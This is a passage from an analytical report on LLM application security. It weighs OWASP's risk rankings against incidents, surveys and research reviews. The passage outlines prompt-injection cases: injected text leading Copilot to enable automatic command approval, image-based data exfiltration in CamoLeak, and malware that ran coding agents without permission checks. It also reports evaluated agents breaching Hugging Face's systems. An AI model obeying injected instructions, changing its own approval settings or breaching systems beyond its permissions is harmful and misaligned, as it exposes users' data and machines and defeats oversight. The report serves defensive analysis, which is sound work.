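The second case, CVE-2025-53773, affected the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's programming editor. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known flaw.) Johann Rehberger, one of the researchers who reported it, explained that Copilot could change a project's files, including the editor's settings, without asking. Hostile text in a web page or code comment could make Copilot add a setting that automatically approved all later commands. Copilot could then run the attacker's commands on the programmer's computer.

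Microsoft fixed this flaw in August 2025 and rated it 7.8 (high). The score is lower than EchoLeak's partly because CVSS classes the attack as local and requiring user action. Human approval is a standard control, but it failed here without any user carelessly approving an action, because the agent could change the rule that required approval. The six government agencies addressed this problem in their 2026 guidance by advising that agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

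CVSS scores measure how bad a flaw could be if exploited, so EchoLeak's critical score is good evidence that the assistant had a serious weakness but no evidence that anyone exploited it or stole data.

#### Cases in which somebody was harmed

Other cases had real victims, but fewer of them resembled typical prompt injection. In August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The code stole access keys and other credentials from programmers' computers. If it found a coding agent such as Claude Code or Google's Gemini command-line tool, it also ran the agent without permission checks and prompted it to search for valuable files. The code posted the stolen data to public repositories under the victims' accounts, exposing more than 2,000 credentials.

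The attackers' program was already running on the victim's computer and could prompt the agent directly, so they did not need to hide an instruction in a document. The case belongs mainly under supply chain, although a coding agent with fewer permissions would have been less useful to them.

OWASP also publishes round-ups of individual incidents. According to the news site Claw Times, the one for January 1 to April 11, 2026 covers eight incidents and maps each to both the LLM and agentic lists. In one, attackers used Claude and related tools to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits against Mexican government agencies. The systems they broke into need not have contained an LLM themselves.

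Some harmful events involve no human attacker. Cross (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes*, reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents found a previously unknown flaw and shared it with each other. In a much smaller case from February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after its chatbot gave the customer wrong information about bereavement discounts.

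| Case | What caused it | Known harm | Closest OWASP entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Researchers' attack | None | Prompt injection, information disclosure, output handling |
| GitHub Copilot flaw | Researchers' attack | None | Prompt injection, excessive agency |
| Nx | Criminals | Stolen credentials | Supply chain, excessive agency |
| Mexican agencies | Criminals with AI tools | Breached government systems | No close match |
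| Hugging Face | Agents under evaluation | Breached production systems | Excessive agency |
| Air Canada | A wrong answer | A customer's money | Misinformation |

Six cases are too few to show how common any kind of incident is, and these are among the best known. They do show why a single total is hard to interpret. EchoLeak and the Air Canada case could each count as one incident in OWASP's data. EchoLeak harmed nobody but could have exposed many companies' files, while the Air Canada chatbot's mistake cost one person some money.

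### Why the databases contain so few prompt injections

Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's reasoning for the "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and takes the low count to mean that the defences are working. But an attack has to pass several stages before it appears in a count:

recorded injections = attempts × success rate × share noticed × share published × share labelled as injection

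A low total could result from a low number at any stage. The table gives two invented situations that lead to the same count.

| | Strong defences | Weak defences and poor detection |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Success rate | 0.1% | 10% |
| Successful attacks | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share noticed | 40% | 4% |
| Share of those published | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those labelled as injection | 50% | 50% |
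| Recorded injections | 20 | 20 |

The second situation has ten times as many successful attacks, but a researcher who sees only the 20 records cannot know this.

#### Strong defences

Experiments partly support OWASP's explanation. Filters can stop well-known attacks that opportunists copy from the internet, and the newest models resist injections much better than older ones. Companies have also kept many assistants away from important systems, so some successful injections would have done too little damage for anyone to report.

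The explanation works less well for vulnerability databases, which record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. SQL injection has had a complete fix for decades, but some developers fail to apply it, so the flaw is still among the most common in those databases. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so even a well-defended assistant is still vulnerable. If databases recorded prompt injection the way they record SQL injection, they should contain a great many examples. They don't, which suggests that something else is also keeping the number down.

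#### Poor detection

An email containing injected instructions can work without leaving any obvious sign. In nearly all the scenarios of the late-2025 contest on indirect injection, attackers had to hide the harmful action from the user, and they succeeded thousands of times. EchoLeak sent data out by loading an image, which browsers do constantly. A company could later trace such an attack to an email only if it had kept the model's inputs and tool calls and knew what to look for.

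Cross also reports a finding by Obsidian Security that traditional security tools routinely miss agents that gain more privileges than they should have. Obsidian sells an alternative to those tools, but the six government agencies described the same difficulty in their scenario of the procurement agent, whose logs looked normal.

#### Under-reporting

A company that discovers a prompt injection in its own assistant has little reason to publish it. CVE numbers exist mainly so that users of a shared product know to update it, so a flaw in a program that one company wrote for its own staff seldom gets one. For a long time, flaws in hosted services seldom got one either, because the supplier could fix them without any action by customers. Microsoft only began issuing CVE numbers for critical flaws in its hosted services in 2024, a year before EchoLeak.

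A new European law may provide better data. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is ...*, explains that the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. They must warn their national response team within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. But the law covers products and does not govern how a business deploys an agent. If a company gives an ordinary agent access to its whole mailbox and a stranger exploits that access, there may be no product flaw to report.

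#### Misclassification

The two Copilot cases directly support this explanation. Microsoft's short official description of EchoLeak uses the term "AI command injection", and its description of the GitHub Copilot flaw mentions command injection but not a prompt. A classifier given only those descriptions could easily label the GitHub Copilot flaw as improper output handling or an ordinary software flaw.

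OWASP's own categories add to the difficulty because they describe different parts of an attack. A diagram in the 2026 edition sorts the ten risks into ways in, amplifiers that make an attack worse, and final impacts. Prompt injection is a way in, excessive agency is an amplifier, and information disclosure is an impact. The stranger's email involves all three, but the victim will first notice the impact and may report a data leak without learning how the attacker got in.

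*なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes an example from OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection. An attacker plants text in an issue tracker, a feedback form or a support ticket. The user's assistant reads it and uses its own higher privileges to copy out code repositories or whole databases, which most incident teams would call a data breach.

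Suppose 100 prompt injections lead to stolen data, and a classifier that gives each incident record only one label marks 70 of them as disclosure. Those 70 incidents are then counted under disclosure instead of prompt injection. The close agreement between the vote and the incident records on disclosure might therefore come partly from incidents that began as prompt injection. The effect is smaller if the classifier can assign several labels to a record, but it remains when the record doesn't mention the cause.

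#### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something that the others do not, so researchers could test them.

| Explanation | What should be true | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | Attacks are frequent but mostly fail, and poorly defended applications suffer more | Counts of attempts, blocks and successes from many companies, with details of their defences |
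| Few attempts | Even an undefended assistant seldom receives an injection | Decoy assistants with false secrets, left open to strangers |
| Poor detection | Companies overlook injections that succeed | Harmless test injections sent without warning to the security team; searches of old logs |
| Under-reporting | Companies know of many more cases than they publish | Confidential reports to regulators or insurers, compared with public counts |
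| Misclassification | Records filed under other risks began with an injection | Two people relabel a random sample and record the way in and the impact separately |

OWASP could run the last test with data it already has. If two reviewers each read 300 of the 6,639 records, they could estimate how often the classifiers missed an injection. They should also check the 1,075 discarded records in a similar way. Some records may be vague because nobody worked out how the attack happened, which would make injections more likely to be discarded than, say, a wrong answer in a news story.

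Misclassification is currently the best-supported explanation, because the official descriptions of the two Copilot flaws are public. Strong defences probably explain part of the low number of successful attacks, but they do not explain why the flaw itself rarely appears in vulnerability databases. The low count is a poor reason for a developer to spend less on containment or to believe that a filter has worked.

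The count for misinformation is easier to accept in one respect, because identifying a case doesn't require discovering a hidden attacker. Readers can often see that an answer is wrong, and journalists like to report such mistakes. That visibility may also make misinformation look more common than failures that are harder to notice, such as prompt injection. This difference in visibility may partly explain why the gap between vote and count runs in opposite directions for the two problems.

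### What organisations report in surveys

Surveys can reach companies that would never publicly report an incident. But the answers depend on who took part and what they understood "incident" to mean, and the three surveys here differ on both.

#### Lakera

In a 2025 report by Lakera, which sells protection against prompt injection, 15% of respondents said their organisation had experienced a security incident related to generative AI in the past year. Lakera benefits from concern about such incidents, but the figure is lower than one might expect from such a vendor, so deliberate exaggeration is unlikely.

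The 15% figure still isn't an attack rate. Respondents may disagree about what counts as an incident, such as an employee pasting a confidential contract into a public chatbot. The other 85% include organisations that were attacked and failed to notice, along with some that hardly used generative AI and had little to attack. And since the 15% covers every kind of incident, at most 15% of respondents reported one involving prompt injection.

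#### IBM

IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* study is larger and has a clearer definition. For the 2025 edition, the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% did not know whether they had suffered one.

The 13% is a share of organisations that had already been breached, so it does not mean that one company in eight had its AI breached that year. If a tenth of all companies suffered a breach in that period, 13% of them would be 1.3% of all companies, and leaving out the condition would make AI breaches look ten times as common as they were.

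The 8% that could not rule out an AI breach amount to about two organisations for every three that knew of one. These organisations had all just investigated a breach, so they had more reason than most to check. This is some of the better evidence that poor detection keeps incident counts low.

IBM's most quoted result is that 97% of the organisations with an AI-related incident lacked proper access controls for AI. Of the 600 organisations in the sample, 13%, or 78, had such an incident, so about 76 lacked the controls. The result fits the advice on least privilege, but it can't show that the missing controls caused the incidents without a comparison with the unaffected organisations. The 97% would be strong evidence if only 40% of the unaffected organisations lacked the controls, but it would mean very little if 95% did.

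The study also found that AI incidents most often began in the supply chain, for example with a compromised app or plug-in. That fits the Nx case and OWASP's decision to keep supply chain among its first five risks. IBM sells security products too, although an outside institute did the research.

#### IRONSCALES

The highest figure comes from IRONSCALES, an email security company that surveyed 501 IT and cybersecurity professionals in the United States in October 2026. According to Cross, most enterprises deploying AI agents had already experienced a security incident involving one.

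IRONSCALES's figure is far higher than Lakera's 15%. Attacks may well have increased between the two surveys, but the surveys also cover different groups. IRONSCALES's result is about companies that deploy agents, where more can go wrong than at companies that only let staff use a chatbot. If half of all companies deploy agents, 60% of those have had an incident with one, and no other companies have had an incident, the rate among all companies is 30%, half the headline figure.

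A random sample of 501 respondents would have a margin of error of at most about 4.4 percentage points. The margin would be wider for companies that deploy agents, because they are only part of the sample. Neither margin accounts for the larger problems. People who have had an incident may be more willing to answer a survey about incidents. Respondents are individuals, so two of them may work for the same company and report the same event. "A security incident involving an agent" could mean a stolen database, a blocked attack or an agent that deleted the wrong file without any attacker.

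#### What the three can and cannot support

| Survey | Base for the percentage | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera, 2025 | Respondents' organisations | 15% had a generative AI incident | A vendor of AI security |
| IBM, 2025 | 600 organisations with a data breach | 13% had an AI model or application breached | A technology company that sells security |
| IRONSCALES, 2026 | Enterprises that deploy AI agents | Most had an incident with an agent | A vendor of email security |

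These percentages should not be plotted together as a trend. They do support the conclusion that many organisations now believe something has gone wrong with their AI systems. They are not evidence for or against OWASP's ranking of prompt injection first, because the headline figures do not separate injections from other causes.

A better survey question would describe the event and avoid the word "incident". It could ask, "In the past 12 months, did an AI system reveal information or take an action because it followed instructions from someone who had no authority to give them?" The survey could then ask how the organisation found out, what harm resulted, and how many AI systems it runs. It should also offer "we would not know" as an answer, as IBM did in effect. The results would probably be less dramatic than most vendors' headlines, but readers could compare them from year to year.

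### The claim that prompt injection appears in 73% of deployments

Many web pages state that prompt injection appears in 73% of production AI deployments, a statistic that circulates more widely than any of those above. Some pages add that the finding comes from security audits. Some credit the figure to OWASP's 2025 list and others to Cisco.

OWASP's 2025 list does not support the claim that OWASP's audits found prompt injection in nearly three-quarters of systems. The entry on prompt injection gives no such percentage, and OWASP built that edition from practitioners' votes and feedback without auditing deployments, so its method could not have produced the figure. When OWASP first analyzed incidents in 2026, prompt injection was not in the top ten by count, which would be strange if its own audits had found the problem so widely.

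The version that credits Cisco can't be traced to an audit either. A real finding would come with details of how many systems the auditors tested, how they chose them and what test they used. The conflicting credits suggest that writers copied the number from each other and attached a well-known name to it. The number should be treated as unsourced until somebody produces the audits.

It is also unclear what the 73% would mean. If "appears in" means an application is vulnerable, the figure is probably too low, since nobody knows how to remove the weakness from a model that reads untrusted text. If it means somebody has attacked the application, the auditors would have needed detailed logs from every company. If it means an attack succeeded, the figure is hard to reconcile with Lakera's 15% for incidents of every kind. A risk owner who wants a number for a budget request would do better to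 attack the company's own assistant and report how often the attacks succeed.

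## Studies that compare the guidance with research

Few publications compare the security guidance with the research. Kiribuchi and colleagues criticized academic surveys in 2025 for not contrasting their findings with practical frameworks such as NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law noticed a similar gap in the literature on technical controls. Most existing comparisons are mappings, in which researchers match entries in one document to those in another or to a collection of papers. Mappings are useful for finding omissions, but the results depend heavily on which documents the researchers chose and how they counted.

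### A review of prompt injection research

Gulyamov and colleagues published a review in *Information* in January 2026 that covers January 2023 to October 2025. They collected academic papers, industry reports and incident disclosures, giving priority to reproducible attacks, tested defences and officially acknowledged incidents. They matched defences to OWASP's 2025 list. For example, they matched checks on where a RAG store's documents come from to Data and Model Poisoning, and encryption of an assistant's memory to Sensitive Information Disclosure.

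Gulyamov and colleagues also find that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lacks prescriptive advice on threats such as prompt injection, so organisations have to turn its general principles into controls themselves. This is true of the framework, but NIST's Generative AI Profile explains prompt injection, and NIST's attack taxonomy discusses defences at length. The review covers neither document, so a reader could wrongly conclude that NIST offers nothing specific. The review also leaves out ATLAS, the ISO/IEC and ETSI standards, and the NCSC's guidance.

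Their own proposal, PALADIN, has five layers.

| Layer | What it does | Matching OWASP risks (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Looks for known injection patterns and suspicious meaning | Prompt Injection |
| Context isolation | Marks and ranks system, user and outside text | Prompt Injection, System Prompt Leakage |
| Behavioural monitoring | Compares tool calls with normal behaviour | Excessive Agency, Sensitive Information Disclosure, Unbounded Consumption |
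| Tool authorisation and sandboxing | Asks for approval and runs actions in an isolated environment | Excessive Agency, Supply Chain, Improper Output Handling |
| Output filtering | Checks answers for private data and signs of theft | Sensitive Information Disclosure, Misinformation, Improper Output Handling |

Gulyamov and colleagues did not test PALADIN. They argue that having to get past several independent mechanisms would make an attack exponentially harder. The experiments on combined filters give little reason to expect the input, isolation and output layers to be independent, because one well-disguised message can get past all of them. The advice to start with monitoring and tool authorisation is sounder, since a sandbox limits the damage even after an injection succeeds. However, the authorisation layer requires approval for all file access, network requests and database changes,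 and Claude Code users approved more than 90% of permission prompts.

PALADIN covers eight of OWASP's ten risks. It omits the two that most directly concern RAG stores, "Data and Model Poisoning" and "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", even though another table in the review recommends defences for both.

#### How reliable the review is

In the preprint, posted in November 2025, Gulyamov and colleagues said they had analyzed "over 120 peer-reviewed papers, industry security reports, and documented real-world exploits", and reported 142 primary sources. It is unclear from the quoted wording whether all 120 were peer-reviewed papers. The published version has 45 sources, two-thirds fewer, but the main findings in the abstract hardly changed, so the additional sources cannot have contributed much to them.

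Of the review's 45 references, 17 are academic papers or preprints, and nine of those are cited only in the conclusion. The rest of the review relies on the other eight, along with news articles, company blogs and documentation. Two of the eight seem to be cited in the wrong place, because they date from 2024 or earlier but are cited for an account of ChatGPT revealing Windows product keys, which the press reported in July 2025.

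The reference list also lacks Greshake and colleagues' early paper on indirect injection, *AgentDojo*, CaMeL, and the studies of adaptive attacks by Zhan and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues. The absence of the Nasr study is understandable, since it appeared in the last month the review covers. The absence of CaMeL matters more, because Gulyamov and colleagues present two-model designs and information-flow analysis as future research, although other researchers had already built and tested systems of both kinds.

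Three of the review's most striking claims need correcting:

- **Severity 9.6.** The abstract gives this score to the GitHub Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773, which Microsoft rated 7.8. Later in the review, the 9.6 belongs to CamoLeak, a different flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat. In that attack, a hidden comment made the assistant spell out secrets as a series of tiny images, one per character, and the attacker read them from the image requests. GitHub responded by turning off images in Copilot Chat altogether.
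- **Five documents and 90%.** The abstract leaves out that the attack in *PoisonedRAG* used five texts for each chosen question. Gulyamov and colleagues cite a vendor's blog for the number, although their own table correctly limits the attack to specific questions.
- **Damaged industrial equipment.** The review includes, among real-world exploits, a PDF that made Claude switch on a pump and damage machinery. The title of the cited source calls it a "SCADA Attack Demonstration" (SCADA systems control industrial equipment). A risk manager would want to know that no factory is known to have suffered this attack.

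The review is a readable introduction, and much better evidence elsewhere supports its general conclusion that no single defence is enough. It is worth checking its numbers against the original sources before quoting them.

### Research on rented models

In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a more careful review of research on model-as-a-service, in which a supplier runs a model and developers rent access to it. They started with 2,316 database records, removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, and followed citations to find others. The final set has 120 studies, 70 on attacks or measurements and 50 on defences.

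For each study, they recorded the type of attacker, the part of the service involved and the security goal at stake. For defences, they also recorded whether a customer could use the defence without the supplier's help and whether its inventors had tested it against adaptive attacks. One author coded all the studies, and another independently coded 30 of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.71 for adaptive testing to 0.94 for the type of study. Readers can see from these figures which judgements were hardest, which they cannot do with the review by Gulyamov and colleagues.

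Zhou and colleagues then compared seven groups of frameworks and laws against the same security goals. The guidance is ahead of the research on resource abuse, such as running up a developer's bill. OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance all list this risk, but none of the 50 defences addresses it.

The study counts only defences that researchers have proposed and evaluated, so it leaves out the rate limits and spending caps that developers already use and OWASP recommends. It also assigns each paper a single type, so it does not count a countermeasure tested in an attack paper. Only five of the 120 papers concern availability and cost, and Zhou and colleagues treat that number as a lower bound.

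The study also found that no framework requires suppliers to let customers verify which model answered a request or how many tokens it used. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints gave outputs that differed from those of the Llama model they advertised. A company might choose a model for its email assistant because it resists injection well, then unknowingly receive answers from another version.

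Customers can deploy 20 of the 50 defences by themselves. These include CaMeL and three other designs that isolate untrusted content, all of which work with a rented model. Customers need the supplier's cooperation to use any of the eight systems that keep their data encrypted while the model processes it. Only two have run on a model with at least 7 billion parameters, and one of those took about five minutes per token. OWASP's 2025 suggestion to use homomorphic encryption is therefore of little practical help to someone building a chatbot.

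Researchers tested 64.3% of the attacks and measurements on a commercial service, compared with 30.0% of the defences. Only five of the 20 defences meant to keep a model following its rules and instructions had a full adaptive test. A developer who copies a defence from a paper will therefore often be the first to try it under realistic conditions.

The framework comparison by Zhou and colleagues has weaknesses. They used OWASP's 2025 list three months after the 2026 edition came out. They also mapped NIST's risk framework and Generative AI Profile but not its attack taxonomy, and concluded that resource abuse is missing from NIST's list of risks, although the taxonomy has a code for it (NISTAML.014). In their review, Gulyamov and colleagues also judged NIST's advice without the taxonomy, the most relevant NIST document.

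### Counting gaps in governance frameworks

Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, tried to measure how much security three governance documents provide. The three were NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's data protection regulator, and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. Five researchers read every line, looking for recommendations that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written. They found 136 concerns, and four industry experts checked the findings. Each concern received a score:

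risk score = probability (1 to 5) × severity (1 to 4)

Madhavan and colleagues report that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed, and that 80% of the high-risk concerns in the UK toolkit remain unresolved. These are percentages of the concerns the researchers found, not of all AI security risks, and their method is not precise enough to justify the two decimal places in the NIST figure.

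The researchers agreed well on whether a passage contained a concern, with scores of 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. These agreement scores do not cover the probabilities and severities, which the researchers settled by discussion. Moving a critical concern from "seldom" to "occasional" would have raised its score from 6 to 9. The formula also produces some strange rankings, such as placing a frequent but negligible problem (5) above an unlikely but catastrophic data breach (4).

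Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the UK and EU documents were never meant as security controls, and they fairly criticise organisations that rely on them as if they were. The study ended in May 2024, two months before NIST published its Generative AI Profile, so some of the gaps in NIST's guidance may have closed since. The researchers adapted their method from an earlier audit by Rock Stevens and colleagues, who found 148 issues in three older digital compliance standards, so vague requirements are evidently not limited to AI.

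### Categories that do not line up

Mappings between frameworks show how differently they divide the same subject. The table counts each framework's entries for three subjects. Kiribuchi and colleagues matched the entries for NIST and ATLAS, and Singh and colleagues matched those for CWE, MITRE's list of software flaws.

| Subject | OWASP (2025) | NIST's attack taxonomy | ATLAS | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
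| Prompt injection | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Data and model poisoning | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Attacks on running costs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A company that marks "prompt injection" as addressed on OWASP's list may therefore have dealt with only one or two of NIST's six entries. Singh and colleagues match two other OWASP categories, Sensitive Information Disclosure and System Prompt Leakage, to the same CWE entry, so a database sorted by CWE does not separate them. They find no CWE entry for misinformation, because a false answer is not a flaw in the software's code.

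A category can also appear in two frameworks but need a different remedy in each. For example, a developer who took the match between prompt injection and SQL injection literally might look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, which is the mistake David C warned about.

Researchers may map the same attack to different entries in the same framework. For attacks that raise running costs, Kiribuchi and colleagues chose ATLAS's entries on cost harvesting and crafted adversarial data, while Zhou and colleagues chose cost harvesting and denial of service. Both choices are reasonable, but a company that combined the two mappings would mistake the difference for a disagreement about security.

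#### Turning a mapping into a score

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks on their coverage of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, at 65.3%.

Generative AI produced the initial list of about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of such systems, and one certified professional did the first review. The prompts required the AI to explain how each threat differed from risks that earlier publications, including NIST's, already covered. This is a sensible way to look for new threats, but it counts against NIST in the ranking because it removes, before scoring, many of the threats that NIST handles.

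The percentage is also hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues report that no framework achieves majority coverage in any category, which seems impossible if OWASP covers 65.3% overall. Their three-point scale probably runs from 1 to 3, and the percentage is probably the average score divided by 3. A framework that ignored every threat would then score 33%, and OWASP's 65.3% would be an average of 1.96, just below the middle of the scale.

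### What a mapping can prove

A mapping can show that a document omits a subject, if the researchers looked at the right documents. It can also show that two teams use the same word for different things. Both findings are useful for choosing a framework or planning research.

A mapping cannot prove that a control works, because each entry records only that a defence is meant to address a risk. Experiments are needed to measure how often the defence succeeds. PALADIN's table counts a list of known attack phrases as a mitigation, just as it does a sandbox. Coverage scores also weight every item equally, so a framework could score higher by mentioning ten minor threats than by dealing properly with one serious threat.

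In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) took a step towards testing a framework by combining NIST's risk framework, ATLAS and OWASP's list into a six-phase assessment and applying it to a test chatbot running Llama 3 8B. They sent the chatbot 50 hostile prompts, three times each. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 15% after they stripped markup from retrieved documents and put delimiters around the text.

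This result applies to those two defences against fixed prompts. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz report no adaptive attacks and no measure of how well the chatbot still answered ordinary questions. An engineer who had never seen the framework might have added delimiters too, so the result doesn't show that the six phases caused the drop.

A fair test of a framework would need several teams to build the same email assistant, some following the framework and some not. The same adaptive attackers would try to break all the assistants, and the testers would report the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks completed. *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made the related recommendation that NIST support testbeds for monitoring whether AI standards are effective.

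Incident records could provide another check. The 2025 study *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* compares AI vendors' flaw-reporting policies with both an incident database and 359 research papers. But a risk can appear rarely in such a database because incidents went undetected, so a match with the incident record would not be conclusive either.

### Why the two literatures diverge

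Researchers usually study one kind of attacker at a time. As Zhou and colleagues point out, those who study prompt injection assume an innocent user and a hostile outsider, while those who study jailbreaks assume a hostile user and an honest supplier. Cryptographers often assume that the supplier wants to read the customer's data. A real email assistant may face all of these attackers at once, so guidance has to cover them together and can give little detail on each.

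Researchers and guidance writers also assume attackers of different strength. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker hundreds of attempts, while someone writing a risk list for ordinary companies may have in mind a criminal who copies a message from the internet. Guidance writers rarely specify which attacker they mean.

Timing explains some of the remaining differences between the guidance and the research. Zhou and colleagues date only 31 of their 120 studies to 2023 or earlier, although some of the others were already available as preprints. OWASP released its first list in August 2023, so it had to rely mainly on judgement. Since then, research has sometimes lagged behind the guidance. For example, Zhou and colleagues mapped an edition of the list that OWASP had already replaced. Cisco, which has its own framework to promote, criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead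 of looking ahead (*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, 2025). Relying on documented attacks makes ATLAS late, but it also gives defenders some assurance that an attack is practical.

Researchers and contributors to guidance also have different incentives. Academic journals and conferences reward novelty, and a spending cap is neither new nor difficult, which probably helps explain why researchers have published so few defences against resource abuse. An attack on a famous product attracts attention, while a new defence is easier to test on an open model that the researcher can modify. Some contributors to guidance work for companies that sell models and have little reason to demand that customers be able to audit those models, though nothing in the documents shows that this is why the requirement is missing.

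Finally, developers need guidance they can use now. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for standards that organisations can adopt and measure and that keep up with changing threats, but these aims can conflict. Filters and warnings in the system prompt are easy to adopt but have done badly against adaptive attacks, and developers can use 30 of the 50 defences in Zhou and colleagues' study only if the supplier provides them. Unlike a researcher, a developer with a product to release next month can't leave the problem open. That justifies recommending an imperfect filter, but not listing it ahead of least privilege, which the developer can also apply today.
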